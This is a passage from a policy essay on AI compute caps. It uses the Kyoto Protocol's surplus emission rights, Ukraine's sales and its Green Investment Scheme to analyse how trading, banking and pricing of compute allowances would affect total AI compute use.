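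A senior UN official, who did not want to be named, called the study "thoroughly researched and probably correct", according to BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'*. The official thought Russia and Ukraine had flooded the market partly in retaliation for the European Union's decision to ban credits from industrial gas projects from 2013. Within days Carbon Pulse's *DIALOGUE* (2015) brought experts together to discuss whether JI had any features worth saving.

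### Why the reserve did not stop surplus sales

Kyoto's main restriction on sellers was the commitment period reserve, the emission rights that each country had to keep. The reserve was set at the lower of two amounts, and this rule determined how much a country with a surplus could sell.

Ukraine had to keep the lower of two amounts, either 90 per cent of its allotment (about 4.1 billion units) or five times its latest annual emissions (about 2 billion). It could therefore sell the other 2.6 billion units of its allotment, which was its entire surplus. Russia, whose emissions were about a third below its allotment, could also sell its entire surplus.

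The rule was meant to stop overselling, and it suited that purpose. A country with an allotment of 1,000 units and emissions of 220 a year would need 1,100 units over five years. The reserve rule would require it to keep 900, so it could not raise money by selling most of its allotment and then miss its target by far more. But a country with hot air could sell all of it and still have enough units to comply. A reserve tied to emissions lets a country sell more as its emissions fall, whatever the reason.

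The treaty also required purchases to supplement cuts at home, but governments never agreed on a percentage limit, so a buyer could argue that almost any purchase complied.

### What governments did with the units left over

The treaty let countries bank unused AAUs for the next period without limit. The rule was meant to reward countries that cut emissions early, but it applied equally to hot air. The surplus could still do much more damage than it had done by the Copenhagen negotiations of 2009. For those negotiations, den Elzen and colleagues modelled the most ambitious targets that industrial countries had offered for 2020. Emissions that year would be 21 per cent below the 1990 level if governments cancelled all surplus units, but only 13 per cent below it if countries could use all of them, including new surpluses created by the offered targets.

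The researchers expected trouble if governments cancelled the units against Russia's wishes. Russia might leave the treaty, and relations over energy might suffer. They suggested compromises, such as a reserve that Russia could not sell but could use if its own emissions grew.

Governments reached a compromise of this kind at Doha in 2012, for a second period running from 2013 to 2020. Countries could still bank all their unused AAUs, but could use them only to cover emissions above their new allotment. A country could also buy banked units from others, up to 2 per cent of its own first-period allotment. Countries without a second-period target, including Russia, could not sell to countries that had one.

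The Doha agreement also prevented new hot air. Countries had to cancel any part of their new allotment that exceeded their average emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine had offered a target of 76 per cent of its 1990 emissions but was emitting about 42 per cent. Over eight years, its target would have given it about 5.7 billion units, while at its recent rate of emissions it would have needed about 3.1 billion. The rule would cancel the difference of about 2.5 billion, nearly as much as Ukraine's surplus from the first period.

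In declarations attached to the Doha decision, Australia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland said they would not buy banked AAUs, and the European Union said its laws did not allow their use. Because these were the most likely buyers, their declarations made the 2 per cent limit largely irrelevant.

Kollmuss and colleagues concluded that more than 91 per cent of ERUs came from countries that probably could not use their old surplus again. Poland was an exception, since it shared a target with the rest of the European Union and could probably use some of its banked units.

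The Paris Agreement, which has guided climate policy since the second Kyoto period ended in 2020, lets each country set its own target and does not issue AAUs. During its negotiation, most governments opposed counting old AAUs after 2020. At Glasgow in 2021, they agreed that countries could count some older credits from projects in developing countries towards their first Paris targets. They did not allow this for AAUs or ERUs, so the remaining surplus has no recognised use under the agreement.

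### How much harm the surplus did

Every country that stayed in the treaty formally met its first-period target. Shishlov and colleagues found that 27 of the 36 countries that took full part did so without needing other countries' units. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Austria, emitted more than their allotments and covered the excess with units from abroad. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions under the cap, so there was little need for the 13 billion spare units.

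Direct sales and JI together moved about 1.3 billion units, a tenth of the surplus, but the extra emissions were probably lower than that. If every AAU sold had allowed an extra tonne, the 450 million sold and the 600 million tonnes from JI would add up to about 1.05 billion tonnes, roughly half of Ukraine's emissions over the five years. This is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because some sellers spent the income on cutting emissions and some buyers would have found other credits.

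The surplus also made the treaty look more successful than it was. The group beat its limit by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of that. Without hot air, the countries would have beaten the limit by only 0.2 billion tonnes a year. The 2.4 billion also included 0.4 billion from rules for counting forests and land use. Without either contribution, the group would have exceeded its limit by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. Credits from projects in developing countries, about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could just have covered that gap.

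The harm stayed small partly because the largest potential buyers were absent. The United States never joined. Canada, which Aldrich and Koerner expected to be about a billion tonnes over its target, withdrew before it had to comply. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that if both countries had taken part, the gap between the group's limit and its lower emissions would have been 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. Over five years, the two countries could have needed some 5 billion units from the others, nearly four times as many as sellers transferred. Under a compute cap tight enough to hold back the largest AI companies, those companies would want more allowances from the start, and holders of a surplus would probably find buyers much more easily than Ukraine did.

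## How selling unused allowances can raise total compute

Ukraine's surplus emission rights harmed the climate only when companies bought some of them and emitted more than they otherwise could have. In the same way, selling unused compute allowances would leave the cap unchanged but could bring the world's actual compute use much closer to it.

### Total use with and without trade

Suppose an agreement gives each nation *i* an allowance *aᵢ*, and the allowances add up to the cap, *C*. Each nation also has a demand *dᵢ*, meaning the compute it would use if allowances were free and unlimited. A nation that cannot trade uses its demand or its allowance, whichever is smaller. Adding up all nations gives

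*use without trade* = Σ min(*dᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

If nations can trade freely, a shortage in one can draw on a surplus in another, so only the totals matter:

*use with trade* = min(Σ *dᵢ*, *C*)

Each unused unit sold to a nation that wants more than its allowance raises total compute by one unit. Sales stop when the sellers run out of surplus or the buyers have all they want. If every nation wants more than its allowance, there is no surplus to sell, and trade changes only who does the computing. The two paper mills were in that position, since both would have used all their permits.

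Suppose governments cap compute at 100 units and divide the allowances by population. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, China 17 per cent and everyone else 79 per cent. Suppose also that the United States wants 75 units, China wants 15 and everyone else wants 10.

| | Allowance | Demand | Use without trade | Use with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 75 | 4 | 75 |
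| China | 17 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rest of the world | 79 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 29 | 100 |

Trade raises total compute use from 29 units to 100, and nobody breaks the cap. The United States does all the extra computing, after buying allowances for 2 units from China and 69 from the rest of the world.

Without trade, doubling the cap to 200 would raise total use only from 29 to 33, because 96 of the 100 new units would go to countries that already had more than they wanted. Dividing allowances by population without letting countries trade them is therefore close to limiting American compute alone.

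How negotiators divide the cap matters much more. If they divided it in proportion to present use, each bloc would receive exactly what it wanted, and total use would be 100 units with or without trade. If they set each bloc's share halfway between its share of present use and its share of population, the United States would receive 39.5 units, and total use without trade would be 64.5.

These calculations assume that holders sell every spare unit. Holders of surplus Kyoto emission rights sold only about a tenth of them, and if holders of compute allowances did the same, total use would rise only to about 36 units. But Kyoto's sellers had few buyers, whereas the United States in this example wants all 71 spare units.

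### Where AI compute is now

The three demands roughly match how AI compute was distributed in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* both put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

Newer figures change the example only slightly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. With those shares as the demands, total use without trade would be 32 units instead of 29.

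China's share of the world's AI compute is hard to measure, partly because many of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. The share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at 11.5 per cent by electrical power but only about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Both figures are below China's 17 per cent share of the world's population.

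The current location of compute is an imperfect guide to demand, though, because American export controls probably keep China from using as much as it would like. If China wanted 40 units, it would use its whole allowance and compete with the United States for the rest of the world's surplus. Total use would still rise from 31 units to 100.

The "rest of the world" also includes very different countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. Some rich countries would therefore probably have allowances to sell. The United Arab Emirates, which has few people and plans for very large data centres, would probably have to buy. Treating these countries as one bloc assumes that they pool their allowances, so total use under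 a real agreement without trade might be even lower than 29.

### Whether filling the cap does any harm

Woerdman distinguishes two ways to judge a sale of hot air. In the formal sense, a treaty works if total emissions stay within the agreed limit, and sales of hot air meet that standard. In what he calls the ethical sense, countries should also avoid legal, profitable transactions that raise emissions, which selling hot air does.

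For compute, the formal test is enough if the world can safely use everything the cap allows. Raising total use from 29 units to 100 would then be harmless, and leaving 71 units idle would waste computing that could have gone to medicine or science, with no gain in safety. A critic who calls the sale harmful must also argue either that negotiators set the cap at 100 because they expected much of it to go unused, or that less compute is always safer.

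Negotiators who wanted total use to be 29 units could set the cap at 29 and allow trade. They might well choose a higher cap, which is easier to agree on, and count on some allowances going unused. But a treaty that was safe only while most allowances went unused would become less safe as their holders built data centres, even if nobody sold a unit.

The claim that less compute is safer is stronger, because nobody knows how much is safe. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower any limit on training over time. A cap that was safe when governments signed it might be too high three years later. Unused allowances would then provide an unplanned safety margin.

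More compute could also speed up AI research, if AI systems do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that take over a growing share of research tasks while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the model, a larger stock of chips supplies more automated research and so produces faster progress. But whether progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient and learns to do new tasks, not on the number of chips. The conditions for this acceleration were met in 49 per cent of the simulations. By this reasoning, going from 29 units to 100 would speed up AI research but would not determine whether it keeps accelerating by itself.

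Total compute is still a crude measure of danger. Barnett would prohibit training runs above a set size but let people keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. By that standard, a world that used 100 units to answer users' requests might be safer than one that put most of its 29 units into a single training run, so the danger depends heavily on who buys the surplus.

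The hot-air objection is therefore strong against a cap that stays fixed while algorithms improve, but much weaker against one that governments revise every year or two.

### Surplus as the price of joining

Woerdman argues that without the surplus, Kyoto's targets could have been looser, perhaps by more than the surplus itself. Critics who take the cap as given also overlook this possibility. The United States at first offered only to stabilise its emissions, and it accepted a cut because the treaty would include trading, with the prospect of cheap units from Russia and Ukraine. Woerdman cites an economic model by J. T. Boom in which the United States would have insisted on a much looser target if the European Union had blocked the surplus.

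Trade could make a compute agreement acceptable in the same way. If allowances were split by population and could not be traded, the United States would have to cut its compute by about 95 per cent, which no American government is likely to accept. With trade, it could keep all 75 units by buying allowances for 71 of them, and countries with few chips would have allowances to sell.

The alternative might also be no agreement, and total use would then rise above 100 units. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate use would go from 100 units to 260 within a year. A fully used cap of 100 units looks much better compared with 260 than with 29.

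Such a bargain can fail, as it did under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States won the trading rules it wanted and then refused to ratify the treaty, while Russia and Ukraine kept their surplus emission rights.

Most holders of a compute surplus would also have much less bargaining power than Russia did. Kyoto could not take effect without Russia, but a limit on compute could take effect without a country that has no large data centres. Such a country's signature would matter mainly if chips might move there. Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to track AI hardware if enough of it ended up in states that refused to cooperate. It would therefore be worth paying for the cooperation of countries that could attract data centres quickly.

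Dividing allowances by population is a poor way to make that payment, because the United Arab Emirates would get very few and populous countries with hardly any AI chips would get far more. The case for giving those countries a large share has to rest mainly on fairness, since the agreement could probably work without them for some years.

### How long a compute surplus would last

Kyoto's surplus came from economic collapse. Woerdman cites Bashmakov, who considered the surplus legitimate compensation for the decline. Most countries with a compute surplus would have suffered no such decline. They never had large AI data centres because they lacked chips, electricity or capital, so their spare allowances would represent computing they might do one day.

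Some of these obstacles could disappear quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that the time needed to get a site running matters most. Computing equipment accounts for most of the investment and costs about the same everywhere. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. Opening data centres a year sooner would move India from fifth to second in their ranking of countries by competitiveness.

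Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Countries other than the United States and China would have roughly 16 per cent of the 2031 total, or 59 gigawatts, about twice the world total at the start of 2026.

The cap determines whether this growth would use up the surplus. If governments froze the cap at 30 gigawatts, the rest of the world would have allowances for about 24 gigawatts but would want more than twice that by 2031. The United States and China would be short too, so total use would reach the cap even without trade. If governments raised the cap to match demand, the rest of the world would hold 79 per cent of the allowances and want only 16 per cent, so most of the surplus would remain. A cap that quadruples every year, as in *Plan A*, could therefore preserve a large surplus.

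The forecast is for a world without a cap, so it is only a rough guide to what countries would want under one. The growth is also uneven. The large announced projects are in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and many poorer countries would still have allowances to spare.

A surplus might also attract data centres. If the agreement counted compute against the country that hosts the machines, an American company short of allowances could build its next data centre in a country with a surplus. Total use would rise much as if that country had sold its allowances, though more slowly, because construction takes years. A ban on selling allowances might therefore only delay the rise.

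### Reasons to overstate needs

Dividing the cap by population leaves little room for exaggeration, since governments can check a census. If negotiators instead gave each country what it said it needed, trade would reward countries for asking for too much, because they could sell the excess at the market price. Without trade, spare allowances are of little use to a country except as insurance in case its needs grow.

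Buyers would have little reason to complain, because more allowances on the market would lower prices. Woerdman describes both incentives in climate negotiations and thinks it naive to expect hot air to be a one-time problem. Developing countries that accepted limits later could also bargain for a surplus, which some writers call "tropical air".

Economic models support this worry for agreements in which each country chooses its own allowance. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) finds that countries that care more about the environment usually choose fewer allowances when they can trade them, but countries that care less may choose enough extra to cancel out the reduction. In the model in *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark, 2010), an active permit market mainly redistributes income, and emissions stay about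 where they would be without cooperation.

These results would apply less to an agreement that fixed the total first and divided it afterwards. If one country exaggerated its needs, the others would get fewer allowances, so they would have reason to challenge the claim. But negotiators might settle the dispute by raising the total. Suppose the rest of the world claims to need 40 units when it needs only 10, and negotiators raise the cap from 100 units to 130 to cover the claim. Compute use doesn't change while total demand is 100 units, but once demand grows, trade lets the world use up to 30 units more than the original cap allowed.

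Governments could also make their needs look larger before negotiations begin. If allotments depended on installed chips, countries would have a reason to buy chips early. Barnett warns that some states might stockpile compute even without that incentive, to keep unmonitored AI capabilities after a limit took effect.

### Saving allowances while algorithms improve

Banking a compute allowance could increase the work it covers. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same amount whenever it is emitted, but a unit of compute does more as time passes, because researchers find ways to get the same results with fewer operations. If better algorithms multiply the work a unit does by *g* each year, a unit saved for *t* years does as much as *gᵗ* units could have done when it was issued. For example, if *g* = 3, a unit saved for two years does the work of nine.

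Nobody knows *g* precisely. Most estimates measure how quickly compute requirements fall for training a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Estimates from individual studies also differ. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 tests, and their main method gives algorithmic progress of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a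 year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Work done by one unit saved for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 4 units |
| *The Price of Progress*, inference only | 3× | 9 units |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 36 units |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100 units |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 2,500 units |
| MIRI | 60× | 3,600 units |

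A small country that banked its allowance might gain much less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it examined to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, saved allowances would be worth most to a buyer who combined many of them in one large run. Epoch AI cautions that the study's conclusions about large runs are based on much smaller experiments.

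Some of the measured progress also depends on compute that other people have already used. Developers can train a small model with less compute by using the output of a larger one, and the estimates usually leave out the compute used for the larger model. A saved allowance would gain less from this technique if the cap meant that no one could train the larger model.

An allowance counted in chips would also gain from better hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts yearly improvement at about 1.5-fold for hardware and threefold for algorithms. Together, that is 4.5-fold a year, or about twentyfold over two years. Counting chips by their computing speed would remove only part of this gain. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index of the capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and communication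 between chips.

Holders deciding whether to save their allowances would compare the price they expected in two years with what they could earn by selling now and investing the money. Better algorithms might raise that future price by making each unit more productive, or lower it by reducing the number of units people needed for the same work. Expecting better algorithms would therefore not necessarily lead holders to save. Any saved allowances would reduce compute use in the early years, when researchers probably know least about making AI safe.

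Banking could do the most damage if governments lowered the cap to offset improvements in algorithms. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and governments cut the cap from 100 units in the first year to 33 in the second and 11 in the third to hold constant the work AI can do under it. If holders bank the 71 surplus units from the first year and sell them in the third, the world can use 82 units that year. Those units would do the work of about 740 first-year units, more than seven times what governments meant to allow.

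## What sellers would earn and what Kyoto's sellers did with the money

A country with spare compute allowances might earn a lot from them or nothing, depending mainly on how tight the cap was and who was buying. Under Kyoto, Ukraine took in about €470 million for a small part of its surplus, but a few years later the same kind of unit was almost worthless.

### When an allowance has a price

Allowances have a price only if the countries short of them want more units than the others have to spare. In the three-bloc example, each bloc receives allowances in proportion to its population and the blocs together want 100 units, so whether allowances have a price depends on the cap.

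| Cap | Shortfall | Surplus | Price if sellers compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 77.4 | 37.4 | Above zero |
| 100 | 71 | 71 | Close to zero |
| 150 | 69 | 119 | Zero |

At a cap of 60, the United States is short by 72.6 units and China by 4.8, while the rest of the world has 37.4 to spare. The price rises until users give up 40 units of computing they wanted to do. At a cap of 150, only the United States is short, and China and the rest of the world together have 50 more spare units than it needs. Sellers would undercut one another until the price fell to zero.

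In every row, the shortfall minus the surplus equals total demand minus the cap. How the cap is divided therefore determines who gets paid, but not whether allowances are scarce enough to sell. If negotiators loosened the cap from 60 to 150 to win over the United States, the rest of the world's surplus would almost triple, but its income from selling allowances would disappear. Compensating poor countries with spare allowances requires a cap tight enough to hurt the countries that use the most compute.

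### Kyoto's price without the United States

The United States was by far the largest expected buyer of Kyoto units. In 2000 its emissions were about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year above its limit, according to *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, by the British climate economist Michael Grubb. The European Union was over by about 260 million tonnes and Canada by about 150 million. Russia was about 880 million tonnes under its limit and Ukraine more than 360 million. After the United States withdrew in 2001, those two countries alone could supply several times what the remaining buyers needed.

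In four models that Grubb compares, removing the United States from the market cut the price from between $15 and $52 per tonne to between $5 and $13.60, a drop of 55 to 84 per cent. A fifth model put the price without the United States close to zero. Prices fell further because Russia raised the official forecast of its surplus and negotiators at Marrakech let countries count some of the carbon that their managed forests absorbed.

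Grubb expected higher prices than these, because governments would not simply buy the cheapest units. Each Kyoto unit had a number identifying its country of origin, so a government could refuse Russian hot air and accept units from elsewhere. Canadian environmental groups objected to paying Russia for doing nothing. Japan had a territorial dispute with Russia dating from the Second World War. European governments had begun costly programmes at home and did not want nearly free foreign units to undermine them.

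Early sales supported his view. The World Bank's *Options for Designing a Green Investment Scheme under the Kyoto Protocol* (2006), written at Ukraine's request, forecast demand of between 130 million and 720 million units over the five years. Ukraine alone would have at least 1.5 billion. Free competition should have driven the price to almost nothing, but Poland and Ukraine both got about €10 per unit in 2008 and 2009.

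The market price later collapsed. In about 2013 Slovakia's environment minister, Peter Žiga, put it at €0.15 a unit, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Interblue re-emerges, claims quotas*. Slovakia had once planned to sell 67 million units at around €8 each, for a total of about €536 million, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Interblue deal is dead or is it*. At €0.15 they would have fetched about €10 million. Spain also settled for 7 million units from Slovakia after planning to buy 27 million, according to The Slovak Spectator (2013). Political preferences seem to have held the price up only while some governments still expected to need units.

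### Earning more by selling less

Sellers can also keep the price up by holding units off the market. Grubb reproduces a model by Criqui and Kitous in which Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours earn the most by selling only 20 per cent of their surplus. The price is then about $5 to $7 per tonne, and they earn a little over $2 billion a year. If they sell more, the price falls so far that their total revenue drops. Other models give different percentages, but in all of them the sellers do best by holding back a large part of the surplus.

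The three-bloc example shows why this is hard to do. Under the cap of 150, the United States is short by 69 units. Suppose its purchases fall by one unit each time the price rises by 1, so that it buys 69 − *p* units at a price of *p*. A single seller would earn the most by selling 34.5 units at a price of 34.5 and leaving the rest unused. If *n* equal sellers each choose how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, each sells 69/(*n* + 1) units, and the price is also 69/(*n* + 1).

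| Number of sellers | Price | Units sold | Income of all sellers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 1,190 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 | 1,058 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 62.7 | 393 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 68.3 | 47 |

A seller who sells one more unit gets the full price of that unit, but all sellers share the resulting fall in price. The more sellers there are, the less each one loses by selling more.

Kyoto's surplus was concentrated enough that sellers could conceivably have formed a cartel. Grubb compared Russia to Saudi Arabia, which could influence the oil price by changing how much it pumped. He thought that Russia and Ukraine might cooperate despite their quarrels, but that the countries about to join the European Union would not. Without cooperation, Russia would hold back units while its rivals took the income. Something like this happened when Russia kept its units while Ukraine, Poland, Slovakia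 and others sold what they could.

The World Bank advised Ukraine to sell early, partly because Romania, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Latvia were already talking to buyers. This was good advice for any one country, and it looked even better after the price collapsed. But as a group, the sellers needed to hold off selling.

If negotiators divided the cap by population, most countries would have compute allowances to spare, so their position would be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and could affect the price by itself, but a cartel would have to include many governments with little else in common. If a cartel held together, it would reduce total compute as well as raise the price. With a single seller in the example, the United States would use 40.5 units instead of 75, and total use would be 65.5 instead of 100.

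### One buyer with most of the demand

Sellers of compute allowances would have fewer buyers to choose from than Kyoto's sellers, who could sell to Japan, Spain, Italy and a few others. At a cap of 60, the United States would account for 94 per cent of the shortfall, and China could buy only 4.8 of the 37.4 spare units.

American companies buying separately would bid against each other, but the American government could offer very little if it bought for all of them. Suppose it bought all 37.4 units, and American demand again fell by one unit each time the price rose by 1. The last unit would then be worth about 35 to American users, but a holder with no use for its allowance would be better off accepting a price of 1 than refusing it. The final price could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 35, even though allowances were scarce. Sellers would gain from a rule that let companies buy directly,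 and the American government would have good reason to oppose it.

If allowances expired, sellers would lose even more bargaining power as the deadline approached. A government could hold out for a better price in the first year of a five-year period, but in the last month it would have to take whatever anyone offered. Letting sellers bank unsold allowances for a later period would allow them to refuse low offers, but it would risk a much larger burst of computing later.

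The sums could still be very large. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. A gigawatt would therefore run roughly 560,000 to 770,000 chips. If a company paid 10 cents per chip-hour for permission to run them all year, the seller would earn about $490 million to $670 million. Ukraine needed four years to earn a similar amount from its AAUs. The 10-cent price is invented, though, and nobody can know the real price before governments set a cap.

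### Hosting data centres instead of selling

A country could also use its spare allowance to host foreign data centres, if the agreement counted compute against the country where the machines stood. The more it could earn from hosting, the higher the price it could demand for selling the allowance.

Few of these countries could pay for the machines themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that data centres in most countries have no chips suited to training or advanced inference. Most hosts would be renting to foreign companies, so their income would depend on whether those companies came.

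*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would. Lokshin, a World Bank economist, modelled trade in computing among 85 countries in two steps. He first estimated the cost of an hour of computing in each country from the prices of hardware, electricity and buildings, corrected for energy subsidies. He then added the cost of delivering it to a buyer abroad. Distance adds to the cost of inference, because users wait longer for answers, but it hardly matters for training. Buyers also treat computing from countries they don't trust as more expensive than its listed price, and he calls the difference a sovereignty premium.

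Production costs differed by only 12 to 20 per cent across countries. Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost and sells for much the same price everywhere, so cheap electricity saves little. A country that produced computing for 12 per cent less than its rivals would lose that advantage if distrust added 14 per cent to its costs. In the model, distrust eliminated nearly all exports from developing countries to buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

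Financing costs also matter more than power prices. If a local company had to pay lenders and investors 10 percentage points more than a large American cloud company does, each chip-hour would cost about $0.29 more. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A foreign company that can raise money cheaply could avoid this extra cost, but it would then own the data centre.

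Actual investment fits the model fairly well. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment of any developing countries, although their costs are only average. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that institutions, policy and risk help determine which countries specialise in cloud services.

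Lokshin had to construct some of his data, including estimates of data-centre capacity and an index of grid reliability that rests partly on his judgement (*Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*). Some large projects are also under way or proposed in places a cautious buyer might avoid. Armenia is installing 50,000 chips as part of a $4 billion investment, and OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina. The finding about distrust is probably right as a general tendency, but it does not rule out individual deals.

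The model also has no cap on compute, and a cap could change the result. If countries could not sell allowances, companies that had run out would have to build in countries with spare ones. A company that could earn an extra dollar from each chip-hour would accept a $0.29 penalty. If countries could sell allowances freely, the same company could buy one and build in Texas, and would have no special reason to build in the seller's territory. A free market in allowances would therefore make hosting a weaker alternative for the countries that needed one.

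The main buyer, the United States, could further weaken a seller's bargaining position. Nvidia, an American company, has an estimated 88 per cent of the market for AI chips of the kind data centres use, according to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*, and the American government restricts its exports. A country that refused to sell its allowance cheaply might also be unable to get chips.

Hosting data centres has advantages that selling allowances lacks. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where public cloud companies keep their AI chips, think that countries with data centres are better placed to impose their own rules on AI. The World Bank, in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), lists growth, jobs and digital sovereignty among the possible benefits, but warns that data centres need good, affordable power and plenty of local customers, and that they can strain the grid.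 Local customers would be few in low-income countries, which bought so little American cloud computing in 2023 that their share rounds to zero.

The host would also keep only part of the money. If hardware accounts for nine tenths of the cost, most of what tenants spend goes to chip companies abroad. The rest pays for power, buildings and staff, and the government can tax some of the profit. Governments often waive those taxes to attract investors, but they may not need to. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model (2026), losing typical American state tax breaks costs a data centre only about 60 per cent as much as opening a year late. A country that could approve a site and connect it to power quickly might attract tenants and still tax them.

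### How Green Investment Schemes were meant to work

Kyoto's sellers did not have to account for their income. Critics in the buying countries disliked paying for hot air, so Russian officials suggested a Green Investment Scheme, under which the seller would promise to spend the money on environmental projects. The head of Russia's delegation supported the idea at the climate conference in The Hague in 2000. The treaty neither required nor defined such a scheme, so each buyer and seller worked out their own terms.

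Resources for the Future, an American research institute, saw a chance for lasting change in eastern Europe. It worked with partners in Poland and Ukraine to give the public a say in how their governments spent the money. Until then, a fairly small group of climate scholars, campaigners and officials had done most of the thinking about a potential windfall of billions of dollars.

The World Bank's advice to Ukraine shows what a careful scheme would have looked like.

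1. Ukraine and the buyer would agree on the kinds of project that the money could pay for.
2. Ukraine would put the income in a special fund within the state budget, where parliament and auditors could follow it.
3. A professional manager, paid according to results, would choose projects by published criteria, and a separate body would supervise the manager.
4. Ukraine would hand over the units in instalments. The buyer would pay after each delivery and after part of the promised work.
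5. Someone would check how much the projects had reduced emissions.

The World Bank recommended that Ukraine deliver the last units before finishing the projects. This protected Ukraine against a buyer backing out, but once Japan or Spain had its units, it could do little to influence the final stage except refuse to buy more.

Sellers also differed in how much they promised. Aldrich and Koerner distinguish hard greening, which pays for measurable cuts in emissions, from soft greening, which pays for things such as training, loan guarantees and customer incentives. Estonia chose hard projects, including better district heating and public transport. Even hard greening did not always save a tonne of emissions for each unit sold. A seller paid €10 per unit could offset the buyer's extra emissions only if its projects cost at most €10 per tonne saved over their lifetime.

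### Ukraine

Ukraine sold 30 million units to Japan in the spring of 2009 and another 3 million to Spain, for €320 million. The government had set up a Green Investment Scheme, with rules on what the scheme could fund. In early 2010 the prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, lost a presidential election to Viktor Yanukovych. According to Climate Action Network's *Ukraine's AAU 'Black Hole'* (2010), by June his government had spent two months looking for the money, and officials told Ukrainian campaigners that the money had not yet paid for any projects. Yanukovych said the previous government had stolen it.

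That December, prosecutors charged Tymoshenko with misusing the income. She denied it and called the case political, as JURIST's *Ukraine prosecutors charge ex-PM Tymoshenko with misusing state funds* (2010) reported. Neither the charge nor her rival's accusation proves theft, since a government can also misuse earmarked money by spending it on ordinary public expenses.

The scheme's results after the change of government are better evidence. According to the National Ecological Centre of Ukraine, a campaign group that used the responsible agency's own figures, the agency had received 987 project proposals by the end of 2011 and the government had approved 363, but only 37 were finished. Those 37 had cost about €3.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the €470 million Ukraine earned from its sales.

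They saved 2,737 tonnes of emissions a year. At that rate, they would need about 17,000 years to save as many tonnes as the 47 million units Ukraine had sold. All 987 proposals together would have needed about 190 years.

The finished projects were also expensive, at €1,278 per tonne of annual savings. If the savings lasted twenty years, that is about €64 per tonne, more than six times what Ukraine received for each unit. Many of the approved projects insulated public buildings, which presumably made them warmer and cheaper to heat. This may have been a sensible use of public money, but it could not make up for the emissions the units allowed.

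On paper, a project needed approval from the agency, a working group of officials, the buying country, two ministries and the prime minister. The National Ecological Centre nevertheless found the selection opaque and thought that some projects might have been chosen for political reasons. Outsiders could not easily find out who had favoured a project or why, because so many bodies had to approve it and so little information was published.

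### Slovakia

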